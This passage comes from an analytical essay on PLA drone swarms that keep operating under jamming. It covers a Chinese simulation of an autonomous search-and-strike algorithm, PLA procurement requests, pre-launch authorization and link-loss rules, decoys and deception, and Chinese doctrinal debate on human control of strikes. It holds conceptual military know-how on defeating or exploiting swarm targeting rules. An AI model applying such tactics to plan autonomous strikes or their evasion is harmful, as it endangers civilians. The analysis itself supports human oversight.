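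*Çin'den savaş alanını değiştirebilecek algoritma*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, explains the last step more plainly. The drone chooses between searching and attacking, picks a target, then calculates how much ammunition to use. If contact with a teammate is lost, the memory still holds the teammate's last known position and the places where the drones last saw enemy targets.

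In this simulation, the swarm continues both to search and to attack. The software also makes the decision to move from searching to attacking, which matters most for human control. Jamming is an explicit reason for the design, a connection that the PLA texts on autonomous strikes did not make. But HG-STR comes from university engineers, so it cannot show that PLA officers have adopted the reasoning.

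The test scenario was a reconnaissance and strike mission over several areas. IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* describes ten drones in a region of 100 by 100 kilometres. Spread evenly, they would be about 30 kilometres apart, so a drone with a short communication radius would spend much of its time out of contact with the others.

Zhang and colleagues compared HG-STR with two kinds of baseline. They report a 37.14 per cent improvement in task completion over traditional rule-based algorithms. The figure could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If the rule-based algorithms completed 50 per cent of tasks, a relative increase would bring completion to about 69 per cent, and a percentage-point rise would bring it to about 87 per cent.

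The other baseline was global optimization, which plans for all the drones together. The advantage over this baseline was speed, with each decision taking milliseconds instead of seconds. DonanımHaber reports 6.6 milliseconds per decision. A drone flying at 200 metres a second covers 1.3 metres in that time, but 400 metres during a two-second calculation.

Press accounts led with a success rate of 100 per cent. A DroneXL article on the paper says that the team claimed a 100 per cent kill rate at combat-relevant speeds and called HG-STR the first known method to achieve it. DonanımHaber limits the figure to some scenarios. The paper's abstract reports a mission success rate of 94 per cent with an extremely limited communication radius. The two figures may measure different things or come from different scenarios. The lower one is the better guide to performance under jamming because the abstract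 explicitly links it to poor communication.

That figure also describes weak communication, since HG-STR still selects and combines messages from other drones. Headlines about drones that keep fighting after jamming tend not to distinguish this from a complete loss of communication.

### Why a simulated score is not a field result

A simulator's designers decide what jamming does, and a communication radius is a convenient way to represent it. But real jamming gets stronger as the drones approach the target. In the earlier example, their communication radius shrinks from 2 kilometres to 200 metres, and a simulation with a fixed radius would miss this decline. A radius alone also would not represent spoofed positions, forged messages or a link that works in only one direction.

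The simulator also limits what the software can attack. The HG-STR graph contains drones, targets and search areas. If the simulated world contains nothing else, the software can't attack a fishing boat or a school bus there, and its success rate doesn't show how often it would do so in reality. A real drone has to tell from a camera image whether an object is a missile launcher or a lorry. DroneXL says deception, damaged sensors and civilians in the frame are among the things that would reduce real performance. It also describes terrain and jamming sources as parts of the graph, although the paper's abstract lists only the three types of object.

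A learned method may also rely on patterns in its training simulator, such as targets that always move at similar speeds. According to DonanımHaber, the team trained HG-STR in a small scenario and applied it to larger ones without retraining. This is a useful test of whether it can handle more drones and targets, but a weaker test of whether it can handle different physics or target behaviour, since these may have been the same in all the scenarios.

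Even in simulation, a perfect score means little without the number of runs. Fifty successes in fifty attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. The kind of failure also matters for an armed swarm, because a drone that misses its target wastes a munition, while one that hits the wrong target may kill people nobody intended to attack. DonanımHaber reports that the team plans real flight tests next, which would at least expose the method to wind, imperfect sensors and real radios.

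### Searching in silence and attacking in silence

Other Chinese papers separate the two activities more clearly. *Cooperative UAV search strategy based on DMPC-AACO algorithm in restricted communication scenarios* concerns only search. It divides a mission into stages with and without communication, which may be lost to interference or cut off by a commander's order to keep radio silence. If the drones miss an area during a silent stage, a later flight can search it. The researchers came from two universities and a unit of the PLA Air Force, so the paper is some of the more direct evidence of military interest in swarms that keep working without contact.

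*Autonomous Attack Decision-making of Missile Swarm on Ground Targets* goes much further, simulating loitering munitions that attack heavily defended moving vehicles without communicating with an operator or each other. The munitions fly at different heights according to their roles. Each carries image-recognition software that identifies targets and estimates how badly they are damaged. On its final approach, each munition assesses the target again, decides whether to continue the attack, and aims for a distinctive part of the vehicle that nothing has hit yet.

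A munition doesn't need another to report a hit if its camera can see the wreck. In the simulation, the munitions destroyed all the moving targets in the area and wasted less ammunition. The method is weak when two munitions arrive together, because both cameras show an undamaged vehicle. Smoke could hide a hit, and a vehicle that can no longer move may look intact. A defender could also make a working vehicle look burnt out. None of these problems rules out the method, but how serious they are depends on how well the software reads real images, which a simulation cannot establish.

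| Result | Type of evidence | Continued flight or search | Continued attack | Inter-drone links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT, shown August 2023 | Flight test on state television | Reported, after the links came back | Strike reported, also after the links came back | Needed |
| NUDT, shown January 2026 | Flight test on state television | Claimed under interference | Not claimed | Needed to switch roles |
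| CETC, 96 drones, 2026 | Engineers' statements on state television | Claimed with "zero signal" | Unclear | Unclear |
| DMPC-AACO search | Academic study | Studied | Not studied | Come and go |
| HG-STR | Simulation | Simulated | Simulated | Weak but present |
| Missile swarm with damage assessment | Simulation | Simulated | Simulated | None |

The evidence is weaker for more dangerous tasks. Flight tests support, at most, the claim that a swarm can repair its links and keep searching. The results for attacking without operator contact come from simulations. The PLA may have run more demanding tests in secret.

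### What the PLA has asked suppliers for

Procurement requests are a different kind of evidence, because they show what PLA units wanted enough to seek from a supplier. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Their study, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes no request for a swarm that operates without communications. The requests it does describe mostly aim to keep machines and people connected:

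- AI for collaborative engagements and for data transfers by and within swarms that mix different kinds of drone
- distributed battlefield networks for both platforms and individual soldiers
- algorithms to counteract an enemy's jamming or interference
- a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres)

The last of these depends on a very long link. A direct radio connection from a ship over that distance would reach only aircraft flying above about 5 kilometres, so lower drones would need a relay or a satellite. The operator's signal would also be about 40 times weaker than in the earlier example, where the distance was 50 kilometres. A unit that asks for such a system still wants real-time direction, though it may want autonomy as well.

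Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees software that helps commanders make decisions as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. A high command that distrusts its junior officers may want to keep decisions at headquarters, which requires working links, or it may come to prefer a machine's decisions to theirs.

The study found no request for operation without communications, but this is weak evidence that the PLA does not want it. The study covers command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and largely leaves out requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles. The researchers had no access to classified documents and found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The researchers also could not tell whether any of the requests led to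 equipment that works or that units have adopted.

Press coverage gave a more dramatic impression. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists drone swarms and autonomous decision-making systems among the PLA's experiments. The swarm requests in the CSET study concern communication and control, and none is for drones that choose and attack targets on their own. CSET plans to analyse the requests for autonomous vehicles later, and any order for a swarm that operates without communications would most likely be among them.

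## What does the human decide before launch?

Jamming is a problem for Li Jiafu's middle category, the human on the loop. The drones carry out the mission by themselves, but a person has to intervene for a strike, which requires a working link. If the enemy has cut that link, the swarm either gives up the strike or relies on a decision somebody made earlier.

Under pre-mission authorization, a commander decides before take-off what the swarm may do, where, when and against what, and the drones apply that decision later. An operator directing the swarm in real time instead decides while looking at the target or at a recent report of it. The commander may well think harder about the attack than an operator with ten seconds to decide, but the commander's decision rests on older information, and nobody can revise it once contact ends.

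Armed forces have long accepted making the decision to attack before launch with simpler weapons such as the basic Shahed, for which a human chooses one location. A swarm that searches for its own targets is instead given a description, and its software selects what matches after launch. A commander who says an attack was authorized in advance may therefore have chosen a specific building or only a type of vehicle.

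The most direct PLA reference to this kind of control is Zhao and Su's phrase "operational authority given beforehand", which doesn't specify what the authority covers. A 2023 PLA Daily article on teamwork between crewed and uncrewed platforms is slightly more specific. It proposes that the task set a starting state, an end state and constraints on the process, and that uncrewed platforms carry out orders fairly autonomously within these, keeping formation and avoiding threats automatically. The orders come from people on a crewed platform in the same group, so the article does not assume a lost link. The same three parts would still suit an order given before launch, since they cover where the swarm begins, what result ends the mission and what limits apply on the way.

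### What an authorization would have to fix

None of the PLA texts discussed so far lists what such an authority must specify. To be usable, it would have to settle at least six things. The middle column below applies them to the forty drones and the radar station, with invented figures. "Inference" marks an item that follows from how such a weapon works and has no basis in these texts.

| Item | Illustrative order | Basis |
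|---|---|---|
| Target or target class | The radar at these coordinates, with this signal and this shape | PLA text in part: Zhao and Su mention an "intended target" |
| Area | Strike only within 1 km of the radar | PLA text in part: Zhao and Su mention "mission areas" but no boundary |
| Time window | Strike only between 05:00 and 05:40 | Inference |
| Force limits | At most ten drones may strike | Inference |
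| Conditions for stopping | The antenna is destroyed, or a vehicle is within 50 m of it | PLA text in part: PLA Daily mentions an end state; the vehicle is inference |
| Link-loss rule | Return, wait, continue without striking, or strike | Inference |

Zhao and Su describe two ways of choosing a target. In one, very small drones enter enemy territory, compare data automatically and approach "the intended target", which implies that a person chose the target and supplied the data. In the other, drones patrol an important area for a long time and attack high-value targets when they find them. In this case, the decision before launch covers a class of targets, and the order must be detailed enough for the drones to distinguish a missile launcher from a lorry.

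An area limit works only if the drones can determine their positions accurately. After eight minutes of the sensor drift described earlier, a drone could be well outside a 1-kilometre limit while its calculated position was still inside. Engineers could shrink the permitted area as the drift grows, or tie the limit to a feature the camera can recognize, such as the shoreline. Spoofing is harder to guard against, because a false position shifts the whole permitted area.

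A time limit is much more robust. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses less than a tenth of a second in an hour, and jamming does not affect it. The drone only has to ignore satellite time after launch, because a spoofed signal could reset the clock. Zhao and Su use "strict time window restrictions" to mean that a valuable target is exposed only briefly. They do not mention a time at which the drones' permission would expire.

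Limits on force are hard to apply across a group. If at most ten drones may strike, the drones need links to one another to count the strikes. Without those links, the commander can authorize ten particular drones before launch, but if the enemy shoots those ten down, the other thirty cannot replace them. In the 2019 article by Luo and colleagues, the swarm would match munitions to targets, so software would make part of this decision. Zhao and Su's extracts contain no limit on force. Their list of possible future capabilities includes releasing high explosives, or "high-energy chemical weapons" against key personnel. The translated phrase may be misleading, since China belongs to the treaty that bans chemical weapons, but it shows why an order has to state which weapons the swarm may use.

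Drones must be able to detect any condition for stopping. They can detect that a radar has stopped transmitting, and a camera may detect a vehicle, but no onboard sensor can detect a ceasefire. Zhang Long, writing in the same naval series as Zhao and Su, insists that war must serve politics however AI develops. Under that principle, a swarm should stop if its government agrees to a ceasefire, but if the swarm is out of contact, only the time limit in its order can ensure that it does. Attackers also have a legal duty to suspend an attack in some circumstances, and a swarm can fulfil that duty on its own only if somebody has translated those circumstances into conditions it can sense.

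The PLA texts are least specific about the link-loss rule. Zhang and Wang do not recommend a response for when a swarm loses contact, and the extracts from Zhao and Su imply that the drones continue but state no rule. A complete rule would also have to specify how many missed heartbeats count as a lost link and what happens if only some drones lose contact.

Permission to strike may also have to pass from one drone to another. If only the lead drone in Zhang and Wang's wolf-pack model is allowed to start a strike, the order should name a successor or state that the permission ends when the swarm loses that drone. Otherwise the software's designers will have made that decision for the commander.

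### Orders that a machine can read

PLA discussion of swarms in 2020 included a call to convert commands from human-readable to machine-readable form. This proposal does not show that the PLA has adopted such a format. It raises the practical question of how much of an ordinary order would be preserved in the conversion.

An order might tell a pilot to destroy the coastal radar before the landing and avoid harming civilians. If a school bus appeared, the pilot could guess what the commander would want, or ask if the radio was working. Software needs every part of the order in a form it can calculate. "Avoid harming civilians" might become an instruction to hold fire if the camera detects a person or vehicle within 50 metres of the target. Somebody has to choose the distance, the list of objects and how confident the software must be to count a detection.

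The confidence level at which the software reports a vehicle can by itself determine whether people live. At one setting, for example, the software might detect 90 of every 100 vehicles beside a target and report a vehicle in 5 of every 100 scenes that contain none. A more sensitive setting might detect 98, missing one-fifth as many, but report a vehicle in 30 of every 100 empty scenes and so stop attacks that should go ahead. An engineer may choose between these settings months before the mission, and a commander who sees only "vehicle check: on" will not know which risk they are accepting when they give the order.

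Machine-readable orders are much easier to check, test and audit than a spoken instruction to use good judgement. Software can scan an order for gaps and block the launch of a swarm that has no link-loss rule. Testers can run the order through thousands of simulated missions, and investigators can later compare what the drones did with what the order allowed.

The format also has to mean the same thing to every drone. The PLA Daily author complains that uncrewed systems have developed separately and that their technical standards make them hard to group with crewed platforms of the same type. Orders could have a similar problem. If one type of drone measures the 50 metres from the radar's antenna and another from the edge of the compound, they will apply the same order differently.

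Because the operator may be unreachable, the drones have to carry the order. Ditter reports Wu Minwen's warning that opponents might decipher a swarm's algorithms, which would apply to the order too. An opponent who recovered it from a crashed drone could learn which radar signals the swarm looks for and what makes it hold fire. If the order calls off an attack when a vehicle is within 50 metres, the defender can park an empty van beside every radar. Encryption would make the order harder to read, but the defender might still work out the rule by watching which attacks the drones abandon.

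### Planning in advance and replanning in flight

In 2018, PLA discussion included a call to move from static advance planning to dynamic autonomous control. The change is attractive militarily because a plan finished before launch cannot account for a jammer that moves afterward. But the more the swarm may replan, the less officers decide through the order they give before launch, and this matters most when that order is the only human control left.

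Chinese research on mission planning has a similar division. Jia and Wang (2021), in *Research review of UAV swarm mission planning method*, define mission planning as matching drones to tasks and keeping them in cooperation. They sort the methods into top-down planning, which works from logic and rules, and bottom-up planning, which relies on behaviour that emerges from the swarm. The review cites a 2018 paper that Jia co-wrote on a case close to the radar example, assigning tasks among different drones in an attack on radars.

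Two older works in the review's reference list illustrate the difference. Harold Kuhn's "Hungarian method" of 1955 assigns tasks to the available units at the lowest total cost. A commander who uses it before launch can read the resulting assignments, for example that drone 7 attacks radar 2. Craig Reynolds's flocking model of 1987 gives each simulated bird a few rules about its neighbours. A commander can read these rules, but the flock's path appears only when the simulation runs. Wang Yingxun, another Chinese author in Ditter's survey, similarly contrasts swarm algorithms with the fixed scripts of single drones.

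If forty drones can each choose among five targets, there are about 9 × 10²⁷ possible assignments, far too many for anyone to review. The commander can instead set limits that apply to every assignment, such as an expiry time or the list of five targets. How much control the commander keeps depends on what the swarm may change within those limits.

If the forty drones may change only their route to the radar, the commander has still decided the target, the time and the amount of force. If they may also exchange roles, the commander no longer knows which drone will strike, but this makes little difference to people near the radar. The NUDT swarm of more than 200 drones under one soldier appears to have at least the freedom to exchange roles, since OODA Loop's *1 soldier, 200 drones* relays the state broadcaster's account that the drones could divide tasks using autonomous algorithms.

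Letting the swarm change its target is far more serious. Suppose the drones arrive to find the radar gone and another one transmitting 3 kilometres away. If the order names only the first radar, they return without attacking. If it allows attacks on any air-defence radar in the area, they attack the second, even though nobody has checked what stands beside it. A commander could keep control of this decision by limiting the drones to sites that people have examined, while still letting them replan everything else.

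Zou and colleagues list weak computing power among the conditions of combat, and it also affects which limits are practical. Checking a clock against an expiry time takes almost no computing, while recognizing a civilian vehicle in video takes a lot. On a cheap munition, that recognition has to share a processor with navigation and replanning. A cheap swarm may therefore be worst at applying the limits that protect bystanders most directly.

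### A civilian vehicle beside the radar

This hypothetical example does not describe a known Chinese procedure. A commander studies recent images of the radar station, sees no civilians nearby and authorizes the forty drones to attack it. Jamming cuts the operator link during the flight, though the drones can still reach each other. A delivery van then stops beside the radar with its driver inside. The operator would call off the attack but cannot reach the drones.

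| Link-loss rule | Effect on the van | Effect on the radar | Effect of the jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Safe | Survives | Ends the attack |
| Wait | Safe while the drones circle | Survives for now | Delays the attack until contact returns or power runs low |
| Continue without striking | Safe from a deliberate strike | Survives, but the drones can photograph it | Prevents the strike but not the reconnaissance |
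| Strike | Probably hit, unless a condition for stopping applies | Probably destroyed | Cuts off the operator but does not stop the attack |

Returning protects the driver even if no drone notices the van. It protects equally well against changes the commander did not foresee, including a ceasefire. The military disadvantage is serious, because a defender with a working jammer can send home one swarm after another.

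Waiting helps if the jamming is likely to stop, but circling uses up the drones' power and gives gunners more time to hit them. If the drones can circle for fifteen minutes, the order also needs a rule for what they do after that. A commander who writes only "wait" has postponed the choice between returning and striking, and perhaps left it to a programmer's default.

Drones that continue without striking can still photograph the radar and the van and bring the images home for the next attack. If contact returns while they are overhead, the operator can decide whether to strike using a current view of the target. This rule requires software that separates permission to fly from permission to attack, and it may be of little use for a munition that can only dive into a target.

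Under the strike rule, the driver's life depends on whether the order includes a condition for stopping and whether the drones recognize that it applies. Suppose ten drones attack using the less sensitive camera setting, which misses one van in ten, and they err independently. If each drone decides for itself, the chance that all ten notice the van is only 35 per cent, so at least one will probably strike. If they share what they see and one report stops them all, the van is almost certain to be safe. But with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent for each drone, the swarm would abandon about 40 per cent of attacks in which no vehicle is present.

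With real cameras, the same smoke or shadow could fool all ten, so their errors would not be independent and the true figures would be less extreme. The comparison still gives a reason to protect the links between drones that is separate from destroying the target, because without those links a drone that detects a reason to stop cannot tell the others.

How often something like the van would appear can be estimated with a simple model. Call a change relevant if it would make the commander cancel or alter the attack. If such changes come at random, once every two hours on average, the chance of at least one during t hours of silence is

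P = 1 − e^(−t/2)

For a 30-minute silence, the exponent is −0.25 and the chance of a relevant change is about 22 per cent. For a two-minute silence, it is about 2 per cent. In the earlier example with the jam-resistant radio, the swarm had no operator for its last eight minutes, which gives a chance of about 6 per cent. Over a campaign of ten separate attacks with 30-minute silences, the chance of a relevant change during at least one silence is 92 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if each silence lasts two minutes.

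These results depend heavily on the assumed rate of change. At a remote headland where something relevant happens once a day, the chance of a relevant change during a 30-minute silence falls to about 2 per cent. Beside a busy road with a change every ten minutes, it rises to 95 per cent. Changes also come in clusters, for instance when a shift ends or people flee a nearby attack, and the defender can cause some of them on purpose.

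The 22 per cent is the chance that something relevant changes during the half hour. The chance that a van is there at the moment of impact is lower, because a van may arrive and leave before then. If every relevant change were the arrival of a van that stayed for ten minutes on average, the chance of one being there at the end of the half hour would be about 8 per cent. A ceasefire, by contrast, would normally still be in force when the drones arrived.

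The chance of a change should be calculated from the last time anyone looked at the target, which may be well before the link fails. If the newest image was an hour old at take-off and the drones then flew for half an hour without contact, an hour and a half has passed and the chance is 53 per cent. A commander can reduce that chance by getting a newer image before launch, even without improving the radio.

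### Leaving less to the machine

A narrower search area helps most when the swarm has to pick out its own targets. Suppose it hunts for missile launchers within 10 kilometres of a point, and that area contains five launchers and 500 lorries. The software recognizes 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers. If the drones inspect everything, they will select about five launchers and five lorries, so about half of their targets will be wrong.

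Reducing the radius to 2 kilometres cuts the area by a factor of 25. If the lorries are spread evenly, twenty remain, and the software will mistake one for a launcher in only about one mission in five. This improvement comes entirely from the human decision about where the software may look. The smaller area is useful only if intelligence has located the launchers inside it. Otherwise, the swarm will find few or none, and the commander may feel pressure to widen the area again.

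An expiry time limits the risk from old information, however long the drones stay in the air. If permission to strike lapses ten minutes after the last contact, the chance of a relevant change in that time is at most about 8 per cent at the original rate of one change every two hours. Without an expiry time, the chance would be 63 per cent for a swarm that circled for two hours before striking. The commander gives up something here too, because a headwind could delay the drones and force them to turn back a minute from the target even if nothing there had changed.

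Brief contact can help more than either limit. If the link returns two minutes before impact and the operator can see the current situation, the uncertain period shrinks from 30 minutes to two, and the chance of an unseen change falls from 22 per cent to about 2. Even the half-second gap in the jamming described earlier is long enough to report that a vehicle is standing 20 metres from the radar. A person cannot read that report and answer within half a second, so the exchange needs two gaps. One gap is enough if the operator already knows about the vehicle from another source, such as a reconnaissance drone above the jamming.

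The commander also has to decide in advance what the drones should do if no answer comes. If they strike unless told to stop, a defender who jams the second gap blocks the order that could spare the driver. If they need fresh approval to strike, the same jamming protects both the driver and the radar. The approval can be a very short message containing a code that the enemy cannot easily forge, the number of one target on a list already aboard, and an expiry time two minutes away.

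## Does a lost link justify letting a swarm strike on its own?

Jamming is a reason to have a swarm keep working without an operator, but it is not enough to justify letting the swarm attack. A jammed swarm can navigate by camera, keep formation, search, store pictures and fly home with its weapons locked. The strong version of the lost-link argument, that a jammed swarm may attack because it must keep working, therefore needs a further premise. A commander would have to establish that striking without an operator is better than anything else the jammed swarm could do, even after counting the strikes that will go wrong.

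Errors in attacking are also much more serious than errors in searching. If the search software misses a valley, another flight can search it, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong vehicle. Engineers can therefore lock a warhead's fuze, the part that sets it off, until the drone receives a coded approval, and put the lock on a circuit that the flight software cannot reach. HG-STR, the simulated method described earlier, uses a single decision network for both searching and attacking, so its designers would have to add such a lock outside the network.

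Many swarms would still be useful with their weapons locked. EurAsian Times reports that each drone in CETC's Atlas system can relay communications, scout with cameras and carry a range of payloads. If jamming cut the drones off from their command vehicle, they could still photograph the defences. Defenders might also waste missiles on them, because they could not see that the warheads were locked. Holding fire is a much bigger drawback for a loitering munition that cannot land, because it then crashes without hitting anything.

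### The cheap-defence argument

If a swarm holds its fire whenever it loses contact, a defender can stop it without shooting it down, and one jammer can stop swarm after swarm. This is the best military argument for letting swarms strike without a link. Suppose a force sends 100 swarms of forty drones against 100 radars, and jamming cuts off 80 of the swarms. If those 80 hold fire, only 20 attacks go ahead. With the same share jammed, the force would need 500 swarms to carry out 100 attacks. At the prices Luo and colleagues gave in 2019, the extra 400 would cost between $16 million and $160 million. The real cost would be lower if the jammed drones came home and flew again, but a commander in the first hours of a landing might care more about the delay than the money.

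The jammer is more exposed than this calculation implies, because it has to transmit and the drones can take bearings on its signal. If a commander has named it as a target before launch, jamming draws the attack towards the jammer instead of ending it. If the crew switches the jammer off to save it, the operator gets the link back. The defender can respond with cheap decoy transmitters or put the real jammer on the roof of a hospital, so homing on the jammer works better on an empty coast than in a town.

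How much the attacker gains by letting the other 80 swarms strike depends on what surrounds the target. The table applies the earlier model of unseen changes to a fixed target and 30 minutes without contact. As before, a relevant change is one that would make the commander cancel or alter the attack.

| Site | Relevant changes | Chance of one during the silence | Of 80 unsupervised attacks, number with a relevant change | Number without |
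|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote headland | One a day | 2% | 2 | 78 |
| Site with some traffic | One every two hours | 22% | 18 | 62 |
| Beside a busy road | One every ten minutes | 95% | 76 | 4 |

Some of these changes would end before the drones arrived, so there would be fewer mistaken attacks than cases with a relevant change.

The argument that holding fire would make jamming a cheap defence is convincing for a fixed target on the headland. Holding fire there would give up 78 sound attacks to prevent two that the commander would have changed. But the argument justifies only limited autonomy, because a person has already chosen the radar and the drones carry out that choice much as a cruise missile does. It doesn't justify letting them choose a different target when they arrive.

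Both the benefit and the risk of letting a swarm strike on its own are greater with moving targets. A missile launcher may fire and leave before the jamming stops, so a swarm that holds fire may lose it. But the swarm also has to recognize the launcher, and in the earlier example of a hunt within 10 kilometres of a point, the software selected about as many lorries as launchers. A commander could reduce such errors by allowing a strike only on a vehicle that the drones have just seen launch a missile, but the defender would then get at least one missile away. The drones would also have to be close by, because a crew might pack up in five minutes, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers only about 8 kilometres in that time.

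The cheap-defence argument is weakest where soldiers and civilians mix. Beside the busy road, letting the swarms strike would add 80 attacks, and something relevant would have changed in 76 of them. The argument does identify a real problem, because a defender who knows that swarms hold fire near civilians has a reason to park radars in towns. But the attacker can deal with such a radar in other ways, such as sending a crewed aircraft or firing a missile aimed using a recent image, without leaving a swarm to judge a crowded street by itself.

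### When the enemy's jammer ends supervision

Under some link-loss rules, an enemy that can jam the link could decide when human supervision ends. How serious this is depends on what the swarm was allowed to do before the link failed.

Suppose the operator has to approve every strike while the link works, but the swarm may approve its own strikes once the link fails. The defender's jamming would then give the swarm the power to strike on its own, and so would a hill or a broken antenna that interrupted the link. With the three-missed-heartbeats setting described earlier, random message losses alone would trigger this change somewhere among the forty drones about every half minute. An officer who wanted to attack without asking for approval could switch off the ship's transmitter.

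Suppose instead that the commander authorizes the strike on the radar before launch, and the operator can only veto it. Jamming removes the veto but doesn't expand what the swarm is authorized to do. People near the radar lose a protection in either case, but here the commander has already judged the attack acceptable without further approval.

Supporters of autonomous strikes can reply that the decision is still the commander's, because jamming only triggers a rule that the commander wrote knowing the enemy would probably jam. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody is responsible, but it is weaker when the operator's approval was compulsory until the link failed. The reasons for requiring approval, such as the risk of mistaking lorries for launchers, remain after the link fails. The commander might say that approval was just a useful precaution when it was easy to get. But then the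 commander should have been willing to authorize the attack without it, and could have given the operator a veto from the start instead of requiring approval.

Given this comparison, a swarm that loses contact should never be allowed to do more than it was allowed to do while connected, though it may be allowed to do less.

### Deception with nobody to correct it

A defender who has jammed the operator link also has a better chance of fooling the drones, because nobody can correct them. Ditter surveyed Chinese articles on defence against swarms, and the methods they describe include false targets and deceptive signals. A defender facing a PLA swarm could put a transmitter that imitates the radar in an empty field, or beside a building that the attacker would never knowingly hit. If all forty drones run the same recognition software, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the others.

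People make such mistakes too. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's radios were working, and several officers were watching the screens. An operator who sees the target only through a drone's camera may also fall for a good decoy.

Engineers can make deception harder by requiring a target to pass checks by several sensors. Suppose the software checks a target's radio signal, heat and shape, and a decoy has a 30 per cent chance of passing each check. If the checks are independent, the decoy passes all three less than 3 per cent of the time. But a real radar with a 90 per cent chance of passing each check passes all three only 73 per cent of the time, so the swarm abandons about a quarter of its attacks on real radars. A defender who knows what the software checks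 can also build a decoy that passes every check.

An operator is most useful after a swarm's first mistake, because the operator can stop it from being repeated. Suppose ten drones strike one after another, a minute apart, and the operator needs two minutes to realize that they are hitting the wrong building. With a working link, the operator can stop the attack after two or three strikes, but without one, all ten drones may strike. The operator can also learn of the mistake from a source that the swarm does not have, such as a call from another unit. People make mistakes too, which is a fair reason to doubt the operator's first judgement, but it does not make up for losing the ability to stop the attack.

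### Doubts among Chinese writers

PLA writers have raised several of these worries themselves. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's survey for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cites three PLA Daily articles from 2019 for the concern that AI running on algorithms fixed in advance may respond poorly to unexpected events, or misjudge a situation because an enemy has planted false information. The articles discuss military AI in general, but a swarm striking on its own has both weaknesses and no operator to compensate for them.

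Wu Minwen warned on China Military Online in December 2020 that opponents could decipher a swarm's algorithms. That makes deception more worrying, because a defender who knows how the software recognizes a radar knows what a decoy has to imitate. Wu's remedy is to encrypt different subgroups separately, which limits the damage from a captured drone. If the forty drones fly in four groups of ten with separate keys, one captured drone exposes the messages of only ten. But a drone that detects a civilian vehicle cannot warn the other three groups unless all four share a key, and a defender who recovers that key could forge warnings to stop the attack.

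CASI's April 2025 study includes another Chinese warning, that commanding many unmanned systems may cause "chaos". This can be an argument for autonomy or against large swarms. If each drone asks its operator for a decision every five minutes on average, forty drones produce a request every 7.5 seconds and two hundred produce one every 1.5 seconds. Nobody can answer carefully at that rate. The PLA could let the drones decide more for themselves, but it could also add operators, fly fewer drones or require a person's decision only for strikes. The warning is evidence that large swarms are hard to command, but not that the author wanted them to attack on their own.

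The clearest Chinese discussion of who should approve an attack comes from Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, in an April 2019 PLA Daily article that Iida summarizes. They divide command into three levels:

- In tactical command, which includes choosing targets and giving permission to attack, AI reacts far faster than people, and the transfer of authority to it is accelerating. They would give automated systems command in air, missile and network defence.
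- In planning a campaign, people could hand over part of the work, including some selection of targets.
- In strategy, people must keep the final decision, including when to start and end combat and how to control weapons that can cause mass casualties.

Yuan and colleagues make an exception at the tactical level. They want humans in direct command when an action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment. An attack on a Taiwanese radar at the start of a war would surely be politically sensitive, and a town or a busy strait is a complex environment. By these criteria, many of the swarm missions in this debate would need a person in direct command, but Yuan and colleagues do not explain what should happen if jamming makes that impossible.

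Their article is the closest thing in Iida's survey to an insistence on human control of strikes. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces calls humans the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare", which is more emphatic but leaves open whether a person must approve each attack. Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming, also writing in PLA Daily in 2019, expected unmanned systems to autonomously search for targets, tell friend from foe and attack precisely. Gao is also credited on Yuan's article, so the exception for sensitive cases and the enthusiasm for autonomous attack do not come from two opposed camps.

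Zhao Xiangang co-wrote a 2019 article on the ethics of unmanned warfare and later co-wrote the *People's Navy* article on authority given beforehand. Iida cites the 2019 article for the concern that fewer casualties could make political leaders more willing to go to war. That concern does not settle who should approve a strike during a war.

A March 2026 PLA Daily article argued for winning through large numbers of small, cheap drones. According to the US Army War College, it still described people as critical for strategic judgement, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments. A van stopping beside a radar after launch would be one such development. If people are to respond to it during the attack, the swarm needs a working link or must hold its fire when the link is lost. However, the article, as reported, discusses the human role in general and does not mention approval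 of strikes.

### Has the 2026 research changed the picture?

CASI also found in 2025 that its Chinese sources stressed autonomy only for non-lethal functions, but this does not hold for all PLA writing. In 2019, Luo and colleagues wrote that swarms would select their own targets, and Yuan and colleagues discussed handing over permission to attack. Zhao and Su's text, which CMSI published in English a year before CASI's study, describes machines that identify targets, decide and act.

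The 2026 material changes the finding most for engineering research. HG-STR's designers let the software choose between searching and attacking, and they tested it with poor communications in mind. Published Chinese work on swarm autonomy is therefore no longer confined to tasks such as navigation and search. However, HG-STR is a university simulation and is not evidence of PLA policy.

The public demonstrations change the finding much less. The Atlas broadcast in March included a precision strike, but a single command vehicle can control all 96 drones in that system. According to EurAsian Times, a military expert told the *Global Times* that the system enabled "autonomous coordination, precision engagement, and system-level combat capabilities". The expert used "autonomous" to describe the coordination, not the engagement. CETC's "zero signal" claim, which Hosford reports, leaves open whether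 the drones would strike.

The NUDT swarm comes a little closer, because its drones can switch to a strike role by negotiating with one another. DroneXL describes the soldier's part as "commanding desired effects" instead of piloting individual aircraft. Who controls the strike then depends on how broad the order is. If the soldier orders the swarm to silence a particular radar, the soldier has chosen the target and the drones only decide which of them will hit it, but if the order is to disable the air defences along a coast, the drones may have to choose the targets as well.

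### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers precautions in attack. Under its second paragraph, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage.

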